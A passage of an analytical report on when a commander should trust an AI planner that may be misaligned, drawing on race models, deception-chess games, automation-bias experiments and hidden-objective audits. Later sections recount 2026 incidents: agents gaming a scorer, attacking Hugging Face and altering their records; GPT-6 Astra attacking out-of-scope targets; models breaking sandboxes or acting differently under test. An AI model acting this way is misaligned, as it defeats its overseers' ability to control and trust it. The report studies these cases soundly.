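When every team knows every other team's skill, the leader has to worry only about the runner-up. It can afford a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, so a close race is dangerous even if both teams are very skilled. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams:

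| Enmity | μ | No one knows any team's skill | Each knows its own skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In each row, teams are safest when they know neither their own skill nor their rival's. Between full enemies, knowing both is never safer than knowing only one's own. But the last row shows that when enmity is moderate and skill matters little, knowing both is safer, because a team that knows only its own weakness takes risks it could avoid if it knew how weak its rival was.

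For two commanders, safety is the time they spend on review, and skill is the quality of their staffs and machines. The model suggests that intelligence about a rival's planner could make both commanders less careful if the two sides are closely matched. But it assumes that the race happens once, that everyone knows how much risk each cut in safety adds, and that a disaster hurts every team equally. The result depends heavily on whether that last assumption fits a battle plan.

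### Who suffers when a plan is subverted

Suppose that whoever acts first has a 90 percent chance of gaining 40 points and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster in which each side loses 400. If the commander acts first, her expected score is 36 − 40, or −4. If she waits, her rival acts first and she still faces the 10 percent chance of disaster, so her expected score is −40. She should act first even though she expects to lose points by doing so. If each side would lose 4,000 points in a disaster instead, her expected score is −364 if she acts first and −400 if she waits. Acting first is still better by 36 points, because the disaster is equally likely and equally bad for her whichever side acts first.

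Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, proves a result of this kind for a race to deploy artificial general intelligence in which the loser gets almost nothing. Under some conditions, which he calls the "suicide region", rivals deploy at an expected loss. He finds that this region grows as the disaster gets worse and disappears if whoever deploys has to bear a large enough private cost for the harm.

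A subverted battle plan usually harms the side that carries it out, so no law is needed to make the commander bear the loss. If the three-division march is a trap, it destroys her army but not her rival's. Waiting then gives up the gain of 36 points but avoids the expected loss of 40, so she should wait. Competition removes her reason for caution only if she would suffer the harm from subversion whatever she did. That may be true of a plan that could start a nuclear war, or of a planner whose objective is to take control from both sides, but it isn't true of most marches.

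*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result about shared disasters. In its model, two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would do enough harm compared with the benefit of winning, both states pause out of self-interest. They race when they are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe. In an intermediate case, both would prefer a joint pause, but neither trusts the other to keep to it. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive, because neither state can be confident of winning.

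The two models differ mainly on what a pause can achieve. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses removes its own share of the risk, and its rival may pause too. Tan assumes that the race has already begun and that the rival will accelerate by default, so a state that waits faces the same danger from its rival. He draws this distinction between his model and an earlier one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint can be stable. Roussel and colleagues' study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and they took the 15 percent from surveys of researchers whose answers varied widely.

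*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives one reason why rivals may cut safety even when it is not in their interest. In the essay's model, each side reduces its work on alignment to the minimum because strategic defeat is an immediate danger, while the harm from misalignment lies in the future. The systems they deploy then become too capable for people to verify. This is partly a warning to the commander about her own judgement, since an enemy massing opposite her line is easier to picture than a hidden objective, even if the expected losses are equal.

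### The official case for speed

Pete Hegseth, the head of the Department of War, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum of January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins", and he asks officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department is to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by law, and Hegseth names testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove obstacles.

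In its AI strategy, the Department of the Air Force (2026) expects threats "too fast, too numerous, and too complex for human operators to manage alone" and says that its advantage now depends on the speed and quality of its decisions.

The argument for speed is strong where delay amounts to refusal. If an enemy acts within hours and the staff need a day to review a plan, the commander effectively rejects every plan she reviews. At a p of 6 percent, she gives up 13.6 points each time, or 272 points over twenty plans. A rival who keeps gaining ground also makes her default worse, which raises the threshold. Hegseth expects faster use to bring faster learning, because soldiers who try a system in the field can report its faults within days.

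Early use can reveal errors but, like the small exercises discussed earlier, may reveal little about hidden objectives. Hegseth doesn't define "alignment" or give figures for either risk, and he is writing about how fast the department should adopt AI, not about whether a commander should execute a particular plan. Which risk is greater depends on the plan. With a gain of 40 and a loss of 400, a p of 6 percent favours speed. If the loss is 4,000, the threshold falls to about 1 percent, so the same p favours refusing.

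The department may also know little about p. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment. The Pentagon office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. An organisation that doesn't monitor its systems will have trouble estimating how often they betray it, though ten projects are too few to represent the rest and the survey was not about hidden objectives.

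### What a rival gains from haste

A rival who executes every plan without review saves time, but he also executes the subverted ones. If he gains 40 points from a sound plan and loses 400 from a subverted one, and 6 percent of his plans are subverted, he gains 13.6 points per plan on average. At 10 percent he loses 4, and at 15 percent he loses 26. Whether his haste is an advantage depends on how likely his AI is to subvert a plan, and he may not know that any better than the commander knows it about hers.

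This reply is weaker in a single war than it is on average. Suppose 10 percent of planners like the opponent's are misaligned, and a misaligned one would subvert every major plan. His average result is a loss, but there is a 90 percent chance that his planner is aligned and he gains 40 points from each plan. The commander can't rely on his planner being misaligned, and even if it is, it may pursue aims that hurt her as well.

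Still, his haste affects her decision only by changing the value of refusing. If a faster enemy lowers the value of holding the line to −20, her threshold rises from 9 to about 14 percent. She should then execute a plan with a p of 10 percent, which she would otherwise have refused, but still refuse one with a p of 15 percent.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is extremely dangerous if, as supporters of the race assume, the winner will gain a decisive military advantage. Similarly, a more capable planner can raise L as well as G. If both grow tenfold, the threshold stays at 9 percent, so a planner's greater ability is not in itself a reason to accept more risk of subversion.

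### Protecting the decision from an opponent

The commander could fix her threshold before the crisis, when no one is trying to frighten her. A fixed 9 percent would protect her from the campfires and the intercepted orders. But if the danger to her line were real and refusing meant a loss of 60, she would also refuse a plan with a p of 15 percent, which is worth −26, and end up 34 points worse off. A fixed threshold also wouldn't protect her from rumours, because they change p. She would do better to settle in advance who estimates the default and what evidence can change p, and then calculate the threshold from the stakes. But Schelling doubts that any government can have a firm plan for every important contingency, partly because some legal questions can't be settled beforehand and secrecy restricts how much officials can prepare.

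Keeping the commander's threshold secret makes manipulation harder. An enemy who knew that her estimate stood at 6 percent and that she would refuse at 9 could work out how convincing his forgery had to be. A misaligned planner could use the same knowledge to adjust its figures, so she should keep the threshold from the planner too, although it may learn a lot from which plans she accepts. But if she hides how carefully she reviews an attack, her rival may assume that she hardly reviews it at all. In Schelling's model, both sides would be safer if they agreed to demand more evidence before attacking, but neither can see how much the other requires. Schelling therefore looks to measures the other side can see, such as forces less suited to surprise attack.

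Testing plans at random can help if preparing to block a march uses up some of the enemy's resources. Suppose he loses a quarter as much by preparing as he would gain from a successful block. If the commander tests every plan when p is 6 percent, he always prepares, and she gets nothing. If she tests one plan in five, chosen at random, preparing isn't worthwhile for him. She then averages about 15 points per plan, compared with 13.6 if she never tests. The improvement is small because four plans in five still go ahead untested. But the planner can't tell which plans her staff will test, so it can't save its subverted ones for times when they won't be tested. Random testing works only if neither the enemy nor the planner can detect that a test has begun.

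Forces that can absorb a delay help more, and they work even if the enemy knows about them. Schelling argues for such forces in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* because they "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm. Suppose the commander has reserves and a second defensive line, and knows she can lose at most 10 points by holding. No feint can then raise her threshold above about 11 percent. If she also has a second route for the march, the enemy is less likely to block the march while she tests the plan.

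Her rival's defences can help her too. Schelling compares the two sides to distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault, and advises that if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. A rival who is confident he can survive a first strike has less reason to launch one on his own machine's advice. But she has to build reserves and second lines before the crisis, because two days before the attack is too late to start. They take troops and money that she could have used elsewhere.

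## Experiments, wargames and surveys on following advice one cannot check

The thresholds worked out so far show what a commander should do, given her beliefs and the stakes, but people who receive advice they cannot check may act differently. The closest experiments come from chess, where programs already play far better than any human. Laboratory games, surveys and staff exercises add evidence on narrower points.

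### A proposal for loyal and hostile chess advisers

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes giving a chess player an AI adviser, or *oracle*, that plays far better than she or her opponent. She is randomly given either an oracle that tries to help her win or one that tries to make her lose. She knows the odds but not which oracle she has. The hostile oracle tries to give advice that seems reasonable enough to follow but makes her more likely to lose.

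Suppose the player and her opponent are equally strong, so that she would win half her games alone. If she follows every suggestion, she wins nearly every game with a friendly oracle and loses nearly every game with a hostile one. G and L are then equal, so she should obey blindly only if the chance of a hostile oracle is below 50 percent. Miller and colleagues want that chance to be above 50 percent, so that she benefits only if she can tell some of the good advice from the bad. They would then measure how unlikely a friendly oracle has to be before she ignores all the advice. If she ignored it whenever the chance of a friendly oracle was below 40 percent, they would consider that a worse sign for future AI advisers than if she did so only below 20 percent.

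They also expect a player who is nearly beaten to obey an oracle that she thinks is probably hostile. If she has a 5 percent chance of winning alone, a friendly oracle can add 95 percentage points and a hostile one can take away only 5, so obeying improves her odds as long as the chance that the oracle is hostile is below 95 percent. A commander whose line is about to break is in a similar position.

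The hostile oracle's task is difficult because it must suggest moves that look sound to a human but turn out badly several moves later, which requires understanding people as well as chess. If the player sees through a bad suggestion in time, she stops listening. The oracle can first win her confidence with strong moves, but these may give her a position she can win without help. A disloyal military planner could face the same problem, because the victories it provides before its betrayal may leave the commander strong enough to survive it.

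Even a friendly oracle may have to recommend a weaker move that the player will believe in, because the best move can look bizarre to a human and a hostile oracle can make any argument that a friendly one can.

### Two games of Deception Chess

In 2023 members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, tried a version of this with people as the advisers. In *Deception Chess*, which a member called Zane organised, a weak player faced a computer program, advised by three stronger players. One adviser was honest and the other two wanted the player to lose. They argued about the moves in a group chat, and each game could last up to three hours.

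| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, rated roughly 800–900 | Max, new to chess |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, roughly 1200–1300 | Komodo 10, officially 1400 but probably weaker |
| Advisers | Roughly 1500–1600 | Roughly 1900 |
| Result | Alex won | Max lost |
| Player's judgement of the advisers | Wrong, with 70 percent confidence | Right about both deceivers |

The ratings in the two columns come from different scales, so only comparisons within a column are safe.

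If the estimates for the first game are right, a player of Alex's strength would normally score about 9 percent against that opponent, so the advice probably helped him even though most of his advisers wanted him to lose. He focused on judging moves rather than people. He treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal, and he avoided risky positions even when most of the advisers urged him to enter them. He found it much easier to tell whether a suggested move was good than to think of a good move himself.

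However, Alex wrongly thought that the honest adviser was probably a member called aphyer, who was a deceiver. Aphyer had followed the strategy of Sobel's enemy adviser, giving mostly honest advice so that he could betray Alex later, but the computer played so badly that the game ended before he could. Aphyer thought another 15 moves would quite likely have been enough.

At move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, recommended an active queen move that would have been a serious mistake. Aphyer, a deceptive adviser, also thought it was the best move, so he tried to talk Alex out of it by warning that the queen would be trapped, which he believed was false. Alex played something safer and trusted aphyer more. A chess engine later showed that the danger was real. So an adviser's past suggestions are an unreliable guide to his loyalty when he can misjudge the position, though a far stronger deceiver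 would make such mistakes less often.

Later in the game, Zane proposed a sacrifice that he believed led to an easily won ending, but Alex rejected it because it looked suspicious. Zane wondered afterwards whether an honest adviser should withhold such moves. Morris's loyal adviser has the same reason to avoid the suspect option. One forum member suggested that the adviser name the move he thinks best, admit that it looks suspicious, and recommend a safer one.

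In the second game, Max misread chess notation at least once and played a move his advisers had not meant. At move 22, a deceiver called Blake urged him to take a rook with his knight. The honest adviser, Conor, insisted this was a horrible blunder, but Max was short of time and took the rook at once. White captured his queen on the next move and won eleven moves later. Max said afterwards that he had been sure Blake was lying, though he may have become sure only after the blunder. When Zane told him there was a second liar, he named the right person with 90 percent confidence.

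Alex won despite misjudging his advisers, and Max lost despite judging his correctly. Their games involve three things that are easy to confuse. *Trust in accuracy* is the belief that an adviser knows the right answer. *Trust in loyalty* is the belief that the adviser shares the goals of the person it advises. *Willingness to act* is the person's readiness to follow the advice, which also depends on the stakes, the time available and the alternatives. A commander may trust her planner's accuracy completely and its loyalty hardly at all, and still carry out its plan because the default outcome would be a disaster.

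### What two games can show

One win in two games is compatible with almost any success rate, from about 1 percent to 99 percent. The games do show that a player can win when most of his advisers are dishonest, and can lose even when an honest adviser warns him of the decisive mistake.

Zane, one of the participants, objected that the skill gap in the first game was too small. In the second game, where it was larger, the advisers could not usefully explain to Max more than a move or two ahead. They had to argue from general principles, and Conor found it harder to show that his ideas were better than the deceivers'. If that pattern holds, having advisers argue in front of a commander will help her less as they become more capable. But this inference rests on comparing two games that also differed in the player's experience and the time lost to confusion.

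The participants disagreed about whether that confusion spoiled the test. One argued that a beginner who keeps misreading the notation would lose even with honest advisers. Another replied that real decision makers also misunderstand instructions and run out of time, and that a good adviser should anticipate such errors. A commander with two days to act is under less time pressure than Max was, but her staff could easily misread an order for a march they do not understand.

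Other objections are more relevant to the decision about the march. One participant thought it would be more realistic to have a single adviser with a secret goal advise over about ten games, but Zane never got beyond two. Alex and Max could compare three advisers, while a commander may have only one planner. They also saw how each suggestion turned out before considering the next, which she cannot do if the march is her only decision. And chess players can see the whole board, so one commenter suggested poker or backgammon instead.

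*AI debate*, a challenge another member posted on the forum, tested people with single positions. Its author wrote the arguments for two imaginary AIs, one truthful and one deceptive. In the first position, three commenters, one of them a stronger player than the author, all chose the deceptive AI's move. This was only a small mistake, because the two moves were close in strength.

In the second position, players could question both AIs. One commenter asked several detailed questions and pretended to distrust both AIs to see how they would respond. He then trusted the deceptive one with 75 percent confidence. Its move was about four pawns worse than the honest AI's. He concluded that he had been far too confident, because he had asked only about replies he had thought of himself, and the reply that refuted the move was one he had dismissed on the deceptive AI's word. Officers who question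 a planner have the same limitation if they ask only about dangers they already have in mind.

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) have since run the experiment on a larger scale with language models in place of people. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, they found that warning a team of chess-playing models about a possible imposter improved the team's play when there was an imposter but worsened it when there wasn't.

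### A clean record at the decisive moment

*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) is a laboratory test of Aphyer's plan to be honest first and lie later. A sender who knew a fact reported it, truthfully or not, to a receiver who had to act on it. They played twenty rounds, one of which counted for much more than the others. According to the 2016 working version, the receiver learned after each round whether the sender had lied. Some senders were machines that always told the truth, and the others were people who did better when the receiver chose wrongly.

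About a quarter of the time, the human senders told the truth until the important round and then lied. This earned them more than any other strategy the experimenters observed. Most receivers were no more cautious in that round if the sender had not lied before.

A lot of caution was warranted, even toward senders who had never lied. In the basic version, 20 percent of senders were truthful machines, and the important round counted five times as much as the others. Out of 100 senders, 20 would be machines and about 20 would be people waiting to lie in the important round. If everyone else had already lied at least once, about half the senders with clean records would lie in that round. If only 10 percent of senders were machines, nearly 70 percent of those with clean records would lie.

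This experiment measures trust in loyalty better than the chess games do, because the sender always knew the truth and could not make an honest mistake. The receivers seem to have treated loyalty as a fixed trait that a clean record confirmed. They overlooked that a disloyal sender with a clean record was much more likely to lie in the important round. The result does not show whether people trust machines too much, because every liar in the experiment was human.

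### Cadets, civilians and aircraft

Most research on how people use military AI is about accuracy. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies, and *algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject its advice despite evidence that it is good. Both can lead to deaths. Failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

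Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. After some practice, each person judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some identifying features hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion and the person could switch answers. The experimenters described the adviser as a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as extensively tested or still in testing. They made the advice right or wrong at random.

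People switched answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts a first answer about half the time, so if people rarely switched when the adviser agreed with them, they switched in nearly half of the disagreements. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI switched on the AI's advice 20 percent of the time, those in the middle about 25 percent, and those with the most 16 percent. People also switched more when the task was harder, and less when they had done well during practice.

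Switching measures willingness to act. Horowitz and Kahn asked about trust separately, but their trust score combines several attitudes. About 46 percent of respondents agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, and 36 percent found it sinister. A commander could reasonably believe that a superhuman planner is both more accurate than humans and sinister, and a single trust score would hide that conflict.

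Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. Their summary tables show that the cadets switched in 14 percent of rounds and the civilians in 23 percent. The text of the paper gives lower rates, 6.5 and 11.6 percent, but the cadets switched much less often in both sets of figures.

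Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. The lower rate of switching is weak evidence for this, because the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 percent, hardly better than guessing, and so had more reason to take advice. A stronger sign is that the cadets switched almost twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested (8.5 percent) as for one still in testing (4.6 percent), while the civilians hardly distinguished between them. (These are the lower rates from the text.)

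However, the advisers described as well tested were wrong just as often as the others. The cadets could not have known this, and it was reasonable for them to believe the description. But an AI planner with a hidden objective could have an excellent test record too, and an officer who has learned to rely on such records would trust that planner.

The cadets' answers to questions about AI suggest that they worried more about error than about disloyalty. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the reverse was true of the civilians. The cadets worried more than the civilians about AI's dangers but were much less inclined to call it sinister, though "sinister" is only a rough stand-in for disloyal. Training of this kind may prepare officers to catch a machine's mistakes but not to deal with a machine that works against them.

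Kahn and colleagues also summarise surveys by Lushenko and Sparrow, which found that some military respondents trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how the armed forces should use and oversee it. Such surveys record stated attitudes, and an officer who favours strict oversight in a questionnaire may still accept an AI's recommendation when an attack is coming.

### Following a whole plan

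Classifying an aircraft takes seconds, and the respondents could usually check the answer against a picture, so strategy games come closer to the commander's problem. *Diplomacy* is a board game in which players negotiate alliances and then write their orders in secret. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) describes twelve games in which 41 players received advice from an AI system called PHOLUS. Depending on the condition, PHOLUS suggested moves, messages to other players, both or neither. Across more than 3,600 suggested moves and 4,300 suggested messages, novices accepted advice more often than veterans did, and both groups accepted moves more readily than messages.

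The novices' behaviour fits the threshold rule, since beginners make weaker plans on their own and so have more to gain from a strong adviser, but it would also fit automation bias. Nobody had suggested that PHOLUS might be working for another player, so the study measures willingness to act on advice when the adviser's loyalty is not in question.

Military staffs have tried AI planning tools in exercises, though under much looser conditions. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two at the US Army War College in July 2025. In the first, a team on a course for theatre-level staff officers used Donovan, a planning tool built on the language model GPT-4o. The instructors discouraged the team from using it at first, and once they allowed it, the team immediately asked it for a solution. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players realised this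 after thirty minutes, yet one still deferred to the tool, remarking, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the delay nearly made the team lose the game.

The officers found the fault themselves in half an hour, so the plan could be checked. It is still worrying that one player went on citing the machine's approval after the team had found evidence against the plan. If no one had been able to check the plan, the team would have had no such evidence, and the machine's approval might have been the only argument anyone heard.

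In the second exercise, student strategists drafted an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their proposal was far less aggressive than the machine's first recommendation, so they did not simply obey it. But neither the students nor the machine mentioned Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought the students should have considered. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that such systems cannot reason about situations without precedent. One omission is too little to support that conclusion, particularly as the students missed the same thing. It is better evidence that a staff and its machine can overlook the same issue when both work from the same scenario, in which case their agreement is little reason to trust the plan.

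Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They report no comparison group or measurements, and GPT-4o was already more than a year old in July 2025. They recommend that planners think a problem through before consulting the AI. The aircraft experiments also made people answer first, and Miller and colleagues suggest that their chess player choose a move before seeing the oracle's. If officers did the same, their commander would have their written estimate of the default before the AI planner could influence it. None of these studies tested whether answering first leads to better decisions.

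### Whether people demand more when more is at stake

The threshold rule predicts that people will accept less risk of betrayal when the possible loss grows relative to the gain, and more when refusing becomes worse. The studies vary in how much evidence they provide about this prediction.

| Study | What it measured | Did the stakes vary? |
|---|---|---|
| *Deception Chess* | Trust in loyalty and willingness to act | Not by design |
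| Ettinger and Jehiel | Trust in loyalty, judged from what receivers did | Yes, but gains and losses rose together |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Willingness to act, and attitudes to AI | No |
| Kahn and colleagues | Willingness to act, and attitudes to AI | No |
| *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* | Willingness to act | Not by design |
| Wilcox and Metcalf | Willingness to act, observed informally | No |

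Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research showing that people grow more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. This may not be what the theory recommends, because higher stakes lower the threshold only if the possible loss grows faster than the gain. Someone who becomes warier of a machine whenever a decision is important, without considering what she would lose by refusing, will reject some plans she should accept.

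A better reason to be warier in important decisions is that a disloyal adviser is more likely to save its betrayal for them. Important decisions then raise p even when the threshold stays the same. Most of Ettinger and Jehiel's receivers failed to adjust for this. People may therefore be too cautious about honest machines when the stakes are high, and too trusting of advisers who have waited for high stakes to betray them. But the two findings come from different tasks, and no experiment described here has looked for both errors in the same people.

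Miller and colleagues' chess oracles could provide a direct test, because the experimenter would set the probability that the oracle is hostile and tell the player what it is. The player would choose between obeying the oracle for the rest of the game and ignoring it. From an even position, she should ignore it once that probability rises above about 50 percent. From a position that she has only a 5 percent chance of saving alone, she should obey until the probability reaches about 95 percent. If players stopped obeying at about the same probability in both positions, they would be responding to how much they distrusted the oracle and ignoring what they stood to lose by refusing.

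## What the conduct of current AI systems says about the risk

So far this report has used an invented figure for m, the commander's credence that the planner is misaligned. By December 2026 she would have some real evidence to base it on. Researchers have planted hidden objectives in AI models and then looked for them, and AI systems have broken rules in tests and on the open internet. Most of this evidence concerns *agents*, language models that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, and little of it concerns planners, but a military planner might well be built from the same models.

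### Searching for planted objectives

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores in ways its trainers did not intend and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. That is encouraging, but with only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent.

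AuditBench is a larger test of the same kind. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of one language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flattered every user, and others quietly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers then trained every version not to confess. Another AI model, the investigator, questioned each version and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. The investigator succeeded if any guess was right.

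The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had a third model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58 percent. The hardest versions had learned their behaviour from examples and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. The average success rate on these was 22.2 percent, and no tool did much better than conversation. Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped with some of the easier versions, but they did slightly worse than conversation on average on the versions with the stronger training.

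A better investigator would probably find more, since this one was a small model with a limited budget. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually in ordinary training.

The commander also needs to know how often an investigator would accuse a loyal planner, and AuditBench does not measure this, because every version had something to hide. Sheshadri and colleagues did find that one tool, meant to make models more honest, often led them to admit to misalignment they did not have. False accusations matter because they make a clean result less informative:

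| Share of misaligned planners the audit catches | Share of loyal planners it wrongly accuses | m after a clean audit, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0% | 4.5% |
| 22% | 0% | 8.0% |
| 58% | 50% | 8.5% |

A newer study, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), had more success using a restricted form of retraining on AuditBench models. The researchers first screened 13 models. To pass, a model had to show its hidden behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model did. The method worked on all seven models that passed, but a sample that small is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 59 percent. The screening was a sensible way to check the method, but it removed models whose hidden behaviour was faint or unreliable, and a careful misaligned planner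 might look more like those.

These studies help the commander judge how much a clean audit should reassure her. She can't get the starting value of m from them, because the experimenters deliberately made every model misaligned.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days.

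OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack, even though the agents recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

Many of these agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Within hours they had answers that would have passed, but they wrongly expected the scorer to read the records of their work and reject the answers, so they studied how to alter those records. METR found small alterations in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

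The agents only imagined that there was a check, but it kept them from handing in false answers, which could give a commander some comfort. It also led them to spend days trying to defeat the check, and to attack another company in the process. An AI planner that expects officers to look for certain warning signs may likewise work on removing those signs instead of improving the plan.

The incident does not show that the agents had a lasting aim of their own. A reader commenting on an investigator's essay for Planned Obsolescence suggests the simpler explanation that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information became useful for doing so. This fits most of what METR found. It fits less easily with the agents that risked failing their own tasks to produce information for the group, though they too were helping to find a way to pass.

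If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 3.5 percent of the agents joined the attack. About 58 percent of those that used the message board did. These figures are closer to estimates of s, the chance that a misaligned planner uses a particular opportunity, and they show how much s can change with the situation. They are not estimates of m, because the agents were copies of a few models and what they did depended largely on whether they had an impossible task and whether they found the others.

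METR had to use AI agents that were often unreliable to read more than a thousand long transcripts, and its data was missing a small fraction of the activity. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The problem is therefore not confined to one company or one episode. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many tasks agents completed without incident.

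### Opposite results for the same model

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, published a test of whether OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, would attack software it had no permission to touch. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI ran the test in a simulation and switched off the filters that normally block attacks.

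Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly what was in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets outside it. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A military planner might similarly treat a vague order from a busy headquarters as approval.

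OpenAI's tests ranked the two newer models in the opposite order, with Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73. Astra's rate was about 6 in 10,000 tasks, compared with nearly 3 in 10 in AISI's test.

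Both results can be right, because the tests put the model in different situations. But Astra seems the safer model from OpenAI's figures alone and the more dangerous one from AISI's alone. A commander would want to know which test is more like planning a battle. A battle offers strong temptations and vague limits, as AISI's test did, but its consequences are real, unlike those in the simulation.

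AISI names this last difference as the main limitation of its study, since a model that detects it is in a simulation may behave differently. The study could overstate the risk if such a model attacks because nothing is real, or understate it if the model holds back because it is being watched.

### Overreach, gaming and lasting aims

The incidents of 2026 include two kinds of misconduct. *Overreach* means pursuing the assigned goal by unauthorised means, as Astra did in AISI's simulation. *Gaming* means producing the appearance of success, as the agents with impossible tasks tried to do. The commander has most reason to fear a third kind, in which a planner with a *lasting hidden aim* carries the same undisclosed goal from one task to the next, as Sobel's enemy adviser does.

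An overreaching planner works toward a successful march but may send the divisions through a neutral country. A gaming planner optimizes for the officers' approval, so it is most dangerous when they can't check the plan. A planner with a lasting aim may propose moving the army out of the trenches for reasons unconnected with the battle. All three could count as misaligned, but they would do very different amounts of harm.

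Suppose the commander believes there is a 15 percent chance that her planner games its tasks and a 2 percent chance that it has a lasting aim. If it games its tasks, there is an even chance that it spoils this plan, which would then leave her 20 points worse off than refusing. If it has a lasting aim, it certainly subverts a plan this large and costs her 400. An honest plan gains 40. Executing is then worth

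0.905 × 40 − 0.075 × 20 − 0.02 × 400 = +26.7

If she treats both possibilities as one and assigns a loss of 400 to any subverted plan, the same credences give an expected value of −1.8 and she refuses. This is the wrong choice, and she makes it because she has treated reports of gaming as reports of treachery. The opposite mistake is to conclude that a system that has only gamed tests can't do serious harm. A plan spoiled by gaming could also lose a battle, and then the loss would be far greater than 20.

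None of the incidents described here shows an AI system carrying a hidden goal from one task to the next. This is some evidence that current systems do not have such goals, but only to the extent that investigators would have noticed them.

### Better results from models that suspect a test

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, reported a large improvement in its Claude models during 2026. It tested them in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox* (a closed computing environment), where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. One column of the table gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files outside the sandbox, from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The other gives the share of audit transcripts in which a model seemed to treat the situation as a test and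 let that affect a choice, from cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

| Model | Went outside the sandbox | Treated an audit as a test |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | not given |
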